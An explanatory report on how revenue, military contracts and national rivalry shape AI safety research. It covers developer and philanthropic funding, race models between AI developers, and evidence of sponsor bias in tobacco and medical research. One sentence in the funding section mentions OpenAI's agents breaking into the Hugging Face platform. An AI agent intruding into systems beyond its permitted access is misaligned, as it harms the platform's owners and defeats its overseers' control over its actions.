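# How economic, military and political interests shape AI safety research

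## What the claim is, and who pays for frontier AI and its safety research

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through researchers' papers for unflattering implications. He says researchers who doubted that a paper would be approved wondered why they should spend time on it.

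He is one anonymous source describing one company, but his account is an example of a much broader claim that economic, military and political interests shape research on whether frontier AI is safe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that run on them. The companies that train these models, which this report calls developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Developers need revenue, sell to armed forces and depend on governments. The same companies and governments pay for much of the safety research.

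The claim has four parts, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Interests affect which risks researchers study.
- Interests affect which results they publish.
- Interests affect whether a result changes a decision, such as when to release a model.
- Interests affect whom the resulting safety techniques serve. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps whoever gives the instructions.

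Whether a company publishes its safety team's findings doesn't show whether it acts on them. It could publish everything and release the model anyway. The former employee's story is some evidence about publication and, because people anticipate the review, about which topics they choose, but not about the company's decisions or who benefits.

### What counts as safety research

Safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists priorities for this research, drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It divides the work into three areas. Risk assessment means trying to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Development covers designing systems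 that do what their designers specified, and verifying that they do. It includes most work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves.

Song and colleagues deliberately exclude policy research, though they say technical solutions are not sufficient for safety. Their field therefore includes a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, but not a study of what the law should require of developers. They also point to "areas of mutual interest", topics on which rivals gain by cooperating, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety standards. If interests do steer the field, these topics should flourish, while work that reduces a developer's sales or takes up its time should struggle.

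Much research on harm from AI is labelled ethics rather than safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% matched only safety keywords (deception, loss of control, robustness) and about 46% matched only ethics keywords (bias, fairness, accountability). They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. I would read that figure with some care, because roughly half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched both sets of keywords. Still, most of the spending figures below count only safety research, so they understate total spending on research into harm from AI.

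### Revenue, armies and national advantage

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the clearest view of the commercial interest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed this prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint, 2026) gives $33 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $17 billion in the third quarter, or an annual pace of roughly $67 billion.

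Anthropic's costs are also growing. It spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Mint puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion and notes that some of the agreements are conditional. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

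A company with obligations like these loses a lot if it doesn't release a finished model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, and Amazon and Google also invest in the company. SAN says in *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* that analysts might judge Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot.

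It is less clear how hard investors can push Anthropic. Its seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Mint, so outside shareholders can complain or sell but can't outvote them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised, which gives it some room to turn down revenue in the short run. This evidence covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has filed for a listing confidentially, so outsiders can't yet make the same comparison.

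Armed forces are also customers, and they can punish their suppliers. In late February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a company out of defence work on security grounds.

Governments also want their own country to lead in AI, and in practice this is mostly a contest between the United States and China. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin describes President Trump's strong opposition to any binding AI regulation, and thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for tighter export controls on China. He also reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if these slow development. Political interests therefore conflict, and a government may pay to test models for danger while hoping that its own companies build them first.

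### Who pays for the safety research

There is no reliable total for spending on AI safety research. The largest gap is the developers' own spending, which is hard to separate out because safety work shares staff and machines with everything else they do. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, which presumably includes whatever its safety researchers used. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* contains a guess of $400 million to $700 million for all frontier developers in 2025, and $700 million to $1.25 billion from all sources combined. I wouldn't rely on these figures, because the same table puts philanthropic funding that year at $150 million to $250 million, and a better-documented count is more than twice the upper figure.

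That count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list by a grant-making platform, which its staff last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Holds a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Donors it advises |
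| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Not seeking outside donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026 |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m | Various |
| Sum of the rows | about $566m | about $1.85bn | |

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses, and some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another. The 2026 column mostly lists planned funding. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation had still not published the list of grants that it said in June it was finalising. Other errors understate the funding, such as the omission of a $160 million July grant from Coefficient's public database. Even if all the planned money arrives,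 the 2026 total would be less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent in six months on computing for training, research and internal use.

One funder supplied about 70% of the 2025 sum, so the views of a small staff strongly influence which projects exist. The money is also tied to the industry that its recipients are funded to scrutinise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That figure covers all causes and is Coefficient's own projection, which Stan could not verify. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*,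 suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends on AI.

None of this means donors ask for lenient conclusions. The more obvious worry is that a crash in AI valuations would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny, although one commenter on Chen's questions replied that the money might matter less after a crash. Some funders evidently take conflicts of interest seriously. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that by default it donates any equity from its investments in AI companies to a malaria charity, to keep its policy grants free of financial interest.

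Public funding for AI safety research is smaller than it looks, and some of it is pooled with company money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs an Alignment Project with a fund of over £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, a company blog post and therefore a weaker source, puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. In the United States, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and robustness. Universities add salaries, students and some freedom over topics, but Transformer reports that the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

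### Models and computing power

Researchers with funding also need access to the models they study. Most outsiders can only send questions to a closed model and read its answers. They can't inspect the training data, compare versions from different points in training, or test unreleased models, all of which would help them find out, for example, whether training taught a model to hide its goals. OpenAI has promised this kind of access to four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The offer is generous, covering source code, internal monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, but OpenAI controls who receives it.

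Computing power creates a similar tie. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any university department has. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry if they want to work on the best models. This is partly perception, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do. But the perception is enough to draw researchers into companies, where their employer's lawyers read their drafts.

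Researchers can avoid some of this by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. But their findings may not apply to the closed models that most customers use, and large experiments still need computing power, which developers also often supply through credits.

### Telling interest from judgement

Thinking Machines Lab, a developer that publishes open-weight models, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits on its own Tinker service for safety research on such models. The suggested topics in its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) begin with ways to make models safer to open. This suits a company whose products are open, but a disinterested person who worried about open models might choose to fund the same work. We can't tell from the grant programme alone whether the company is acting from interest, honest conviction, or both.

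The claim can be true even if the researchers are sincere, so asking them doesn't settle whether it is. If a company hires people who already think its favoured problems are the important ones, and gives its computing power to the teams whose results it can use, the field's agenda tilts towards the company's interests.

Contracts that protect researchers' independence limit only part of a funder's influence. OpenAI has committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children whose teams keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative findings, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Those terms protect the results, but OpenAI still chose which subject to fund.

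A case where a company's interests conflict with its judgement would help test the claim, but even such cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The delay presumably hurt it commercially, which counts against the crudest version of the claim. But Anthropic also sells itself as the careful developer and has its own reasons to keep a valuable model secure. Readers also disagree about the prospectus as a whole. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) called it one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade for its talk of existential risk, whereas Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

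The argument has to draw on several kinds of evidence, each with limits. Formal models of a race can show that rivals would skimp on safety under certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. Decades of records show what sponsorship did to research in tobacco and medicine, but how much of this applies to AI is uncertain. Publication counts leave out whatever companies held back. Company policies and government records have dates, so one can check whether a promise weakened after a rival's move, although the order of events doesn't prove the cause. Case reports and insiders' testimony get closest to actual decisions, but they come from a handful of episodes and from people who chose to speak. A field experiment provides the best evidence on cause because it can change who pays an auditor while holding the rest fixed, but the relevant one took place in another industry.

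## Models of a race between developers

A developer that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. If every developer acts on this concern, all of them may take less care than any of them would like. Game theorists study such situations by writing down what each competitor can choose and what it gains or loses from each outcome, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Much of the later work on AI races builds on a short model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

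### The 2013 model

The rules are as follows:

- There are n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so every precaution costs some speed.
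- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is therefore what a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research in 2013, because groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was.

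Suppose all the teams choose the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That comes to ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

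se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne), with a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Four teams each choose 0.25, which raises the chance to 75%.

Teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still have reason to cut safety. Suppose two teams begin at full safety, each with a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54, even after allowing for the disaster it might cause. If the other team does the same, their chances are even again, but each now expects only 0.45. Both have reason to keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25, half of what full safety would have given them.

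With e = 0.5, the same two teams choose s = 1, and there is no disaster. Losing to a safe rival is now worth 0.5, so cutting s to 0.9 would lower a team's payoff from 0.75 to about 0.74. The danger depends heavily on how much each team minds losing. An enmity of 1 is extreme, since it means that a rival's safe success is as bad as a catastrophe. That might describe a company that cares only about the prize, but hardly a person who expects to die in the catastrophe. Milder enmity can still lead teams to cut safety if there are enough competitors. With five teams and μ = 1, full safety is stable only if e is 0.2 or less.

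### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the case where each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A team then chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. The most capable team always wins, but it doesn't know how far ahead it is and gives up some safety in case a rival is close.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The runner-up can win only by giving up enough safety to close the gap, which isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can deter the runner-up only by keeping its safety at 0.2 or lower.

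The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams have no information about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues called the curse of too much information. This result depends partly on their assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team slightly behind can still win. Rivals who see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and take more care, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. In a race with a lot of luck, the first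 effect is larger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The 2013 warning about information therefore seems sensitive to the model's assumptions. The result on enmity is more robust. Extra teams increase the danger in most cases, but when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams reduce it by making a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

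### Buying safety and performance with the same chips

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety always reduces a developer's lead by one unit. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) instead have each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. In their main case, any developer can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins.

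In this model, the effect of cheaper computing power depends on how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe, written as θ. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely when θ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. At θ = 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. Above 1, the developers' extra performance creates danger faster than their extra safety spending removes it.

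Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals effectively drop out and it can spend freely on safety. But a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes disaster more likely, because the rivals cut corners on safety to keep up. These results are less firm than those of 2013 because Jensen and colleagues checked them by computer at a finite set of values and did not prove them.

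*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of the pool goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions on it. It also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up.

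### When rivals can watch and respond

In all of these models each competitor chooses once, whereas real developers see what their rivals release and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the best recent treatment of this, models two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle without danger, rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The model has no finishing line and no single prize. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

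The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Here, one unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability.

- If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under joint pacing by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. When the risk of disaster is lower than that, they prefer to race and accept the danger, and lasting restraint is impossible.
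- A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α = 1. When the risk is higher than that, even a firm whose rival always races does better to slow down for a while, so permanent racing is no longer stable.
- When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is stable too. Each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

Risk here means the constant rate of disaster that would hurt a racing firm as much as the actual, changing rate. In one case where this risk is 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that won't follow gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The leader therefore keeps racing, although it gains only about 1.5% by doing so.

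Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of seeing a rival's progress. Armstrong and colleagues model a single contest, in which knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, one can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. An independent evaluator working inside a company could therefore help by showing rivals that the company is keeping to an agreed pace. This is relevant to the calls from several chief executives in September 2026 to slow frontier AI development.

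Fudenberg and Koh's model can't explain how much safety research firms fund, because it assumes that the safety threshold rises by itself. They do show that faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by waiting.

Experiments offer a small check on whether people behave this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two imaginary companies each choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. The game lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe always earns more in that round, but each Unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. When people played the game in the study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, and players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. That fits the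 2013 prediction that weak teams take the most risk when they know they are weak. However, the stakes were very different from those a real developer faces, and a player who chose Unsafe endangered only their own winnings.

### One prize, costly safety and no regulator

The assumption of a single winner doesn't fit the present market, where Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly even though OpenAI and Google sell competing models. The assumption makes sense only if the first very powerful AI gives its owner a lasting advantage, and nobody knows whether it will. But firms can race without a single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits throughout and still race when the risk is low.

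The assumption that safety always slows a developer down is weaker. One reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the 2013 model on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that teams may have to be safe in some respects to be effective at all. Jensen and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable, so safety may hold a developer back only a little or even help it.

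*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this reply with an economic model of a supply chain, in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In the economic model, competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, although they also sell products directly.

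Customers push developers towards some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, because the harm would fall on other people. If this is right, competition should lead developers to favour safety research on faults that customers notice and neglect research on dangers to everyone else.

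Regulation can also change the result. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier work in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduced risk under certain conditions, though the taxes could also suppress useful innovation. A government can impose such measures on companies in its own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the familiar objection that no similar authority exists over states, and a government that fears falling behind may prefer weak rules.

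In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan (2026) models the accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. One company slowing down alone doesn't achieve much either, because its rivals slow down by less than it does.

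### How large the effect might be

Gan gives numerical estimates for a race between companies, which is unusual. The estimates cover the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%.

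Gan says that these figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the paper can't be evidence that real competition is that strong. The results also change with the inputs. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but 44% if it is 25%. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the companies behave as Gan assumed.

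The same difficulty affects the simpler models. The chance of disaster for two teams rises from 0% to 50% as e rises from 0.5 to 1, but Armstrong and colleagues had no measurements of e for any real company. The models do show that a race can lower safety even if no one is reckless, misinformed or insincere. Finding out how much safety real developers have given up requires studying their behaviour rather than doing more modelling.

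### Talk of a race

Describing AI development as a race may also affect how developers behave. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat this description as a risk separate from an actual race. A government or company that believes it is in a race has a reason to cut corners on safety, and rivals that see it doing so have a reason to do the same.

In these models, this could happen in two ways. Describing a rival's success as a catastrophe raises e, and in the two-team example that alone can change the outcome from full safety to a 50% chance of disaster. Talk can also change what firms expect of each other. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both racing and restraint are stable, a firm that becomes convinced its rival will race does best to race too.

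Some of the people who spread this story benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety regulation. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his earlier argument. The story may also be partly true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves acknowledged in 2018 that companies were competing for scarce researchers and that China had announced national goals for AI leadership.

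A race can affect safety even when one side has misjudged the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American atomic bomb project, where the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and asked for more time to check. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. The government continued partly because it didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing for the bomb.

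## What funding did to research in tobacco, medicine and military science

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions, or ask questions, that suit the sponsor. The best evidence on it comes from medicine, which has hundreds of studies comparing research that companies paid for with research they didn't, and from tobacco, where lawsuits opened the companies' private files. There is no large body of studies making the same comparison for AI safety research and the developers who fund it.

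Biased conclusions are easier to detect than a biased choice of questions. If a company funds a trial that favors its drug, other researchers can repeat the trial and get a different result, but there is no result to check when the company's money draws researchers away from a question altogether.

### Reviews of passive smoking

By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that breathing other people's smoke causes disease, but published reviews of the evidence still disagreed. Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 for *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Two trained assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find.

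*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (BMJ, 1998) reports that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties called passive smoking harmless, compared with 13% of the other 75 reviews. Authors with ties wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that reached this conclusion.

Barnes and Bero found that 29 of 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties (94%) concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of 75 other reviews (13%). Reviews by authors with ties were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. BMJ reported "88 times more likely" because it misread the paper's main result, an odds ratio of 88.4. The raw odds were 29 to 2 and 10 to 65, a ratio of about 94, and adjusting for each review's quality, peer review, topic and year lowers this to 88.4. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because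 only two reviews by authors with ties did not call passive smoking harmless. Had there been four, the raw odds ratio would have been 44.

A sevenfold difference is still large, and the quality of the reviews doesn't explain it, but it doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. An author counted as having ties if they were known to have taken the industry's money or joined in activities it sponsored, whether or not the industry paid for the review. Tobacco companies had an obvious reason to support scientists who already doubted the danger. The industry could therefore have tilted the literature by finding such scientists and helping them publish more, which would mislead policymakers just as badly.

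### What the tobacco companies' files showed

The companies' own documents are better evidence of motive. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* draws on the millions of documents that became public through lawsuits in the 1990s. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting describe a plan to form teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive". In 1966, lawyers began making many of the funding decisions at the Council for Tobacco Research, which the industry presented as a funder of independent science.

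One of Bero's cases is a clear example of a biased answer. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking passive smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco industry objected that he had misclassified some of his subjects, and three companies paid for a study in Japan to support the objection. An industry law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. The paper appeared in 1995 with an industry consultant as its only author. It acknowledged the companies' funding but not the roles of the lawyers and the scientist. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later showed that the published analysis left out data that didn't support the objection, and that including them changed the conclusion.

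The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988, is an example of how funding can bias the questions researchers study. In 1992 the center removed tobacco smoke from its mission statement. Between 1989 and 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects that a scientific board had reviewed, and 70% of these projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave a further $4 million to projects that tobacco executives approved. Almost two thirds of those concerned passive smoking, but most measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than whether it made them ill. Bero suggests that the industry wanted figures to support its claim that people breathed in too little smoke to be harmed.

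Many of these projects may have been good science. A reviewer checking each one for errors could have approved them all without noticing that the center was avoiding the main question.

Promises of academic freedom don't fully solve either problem. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions about passive smoking changed. The paper rejects the defence that academics keep the final say over their text, because the industry's money also helps favourable messages get published and spread.

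### Trials of drugs and medical devices

Medicine is probably a closer comparison for AI than tobacco, because most drug companies sell products that help people and need research to improve them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers compared more than 8,000 trials. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

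| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product looks effective | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for this ratio and low for overall conclusions. We can learn almost nothing from the figure on harm, because its confidence interval includes both large biases towards the sponsor and large biases against it.

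Sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding (hiding who received which treatment) and about the same on random allocation, follow-up and selective reporting. A reader using the standard quality checks would therefore miss the bias.

The funding effect seems to come partly from what companies chose to test. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors can't learn from even a flawless trial of this kind whether a competitor's drug works better. Companies may also leave disappointing trials unpublished, which *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists among the likely causes of the effect. Some of the effect may be innocent, because a company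 has good reason to pay for a large trial only when early tests look promising.

Studies don't always find a link between industry sponsorship and positive results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a link and six didn't. Only two of the 11 searched for trials systematically, so this is weak evidence either way.

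Food research gives a more striking result from a smaller sample. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

More recent data suggest that the amount of industry involvement matters too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. All of these trials had some industry funding, so the comparison can't show how often independent trials would have favoured the same products.

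### Which questions researchers ask

National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) records a talk in which Bero described a scoping review, a broad survey of the literature, on how sponsors influence research agendas. She and her colleagues found 36 relevant studies:

- Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor. Industry tended to favour work on products and activities that it could sell.
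- Seven used internal company documents, which showed companies redirecting whole fields towards topics that helped their legal and policy positions.
- Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who generally knew that a sponsor could influence their priorities.

The review gives no overall effect size like Cochrane's. The 36 studies measured different things, and there is no obvious standard for how much attention each question should get. For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% looked at physical inactivity as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food. This looks like an attempt to shift blame, but inactivity does harm people's health. To measure the bias, one would need to know what the same scientists would have studied with other funding.

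Asking researchers whether funders influence their work isn't a good way to measure that influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether industry skews academic agendas, and that researchers may not notice outside influence on their own agendas. An agenda can also spread to researchers who never received the funding, for instance because a topic has more journals, conferences and jobs. Comparing sponsored scientists with unsponsored ones would then underestimate the effect of funding.

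### The US Navy and the ocean

In her book *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examines a military sponsor, the US Navy, which was the main funder of American marine research during the Cold War. The Navy needed to know the shape of the seabed and how the water around its submarines behaved. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* explains that this funding helped transform scientists' understanding of plate tectonics and deep ocean circulation.

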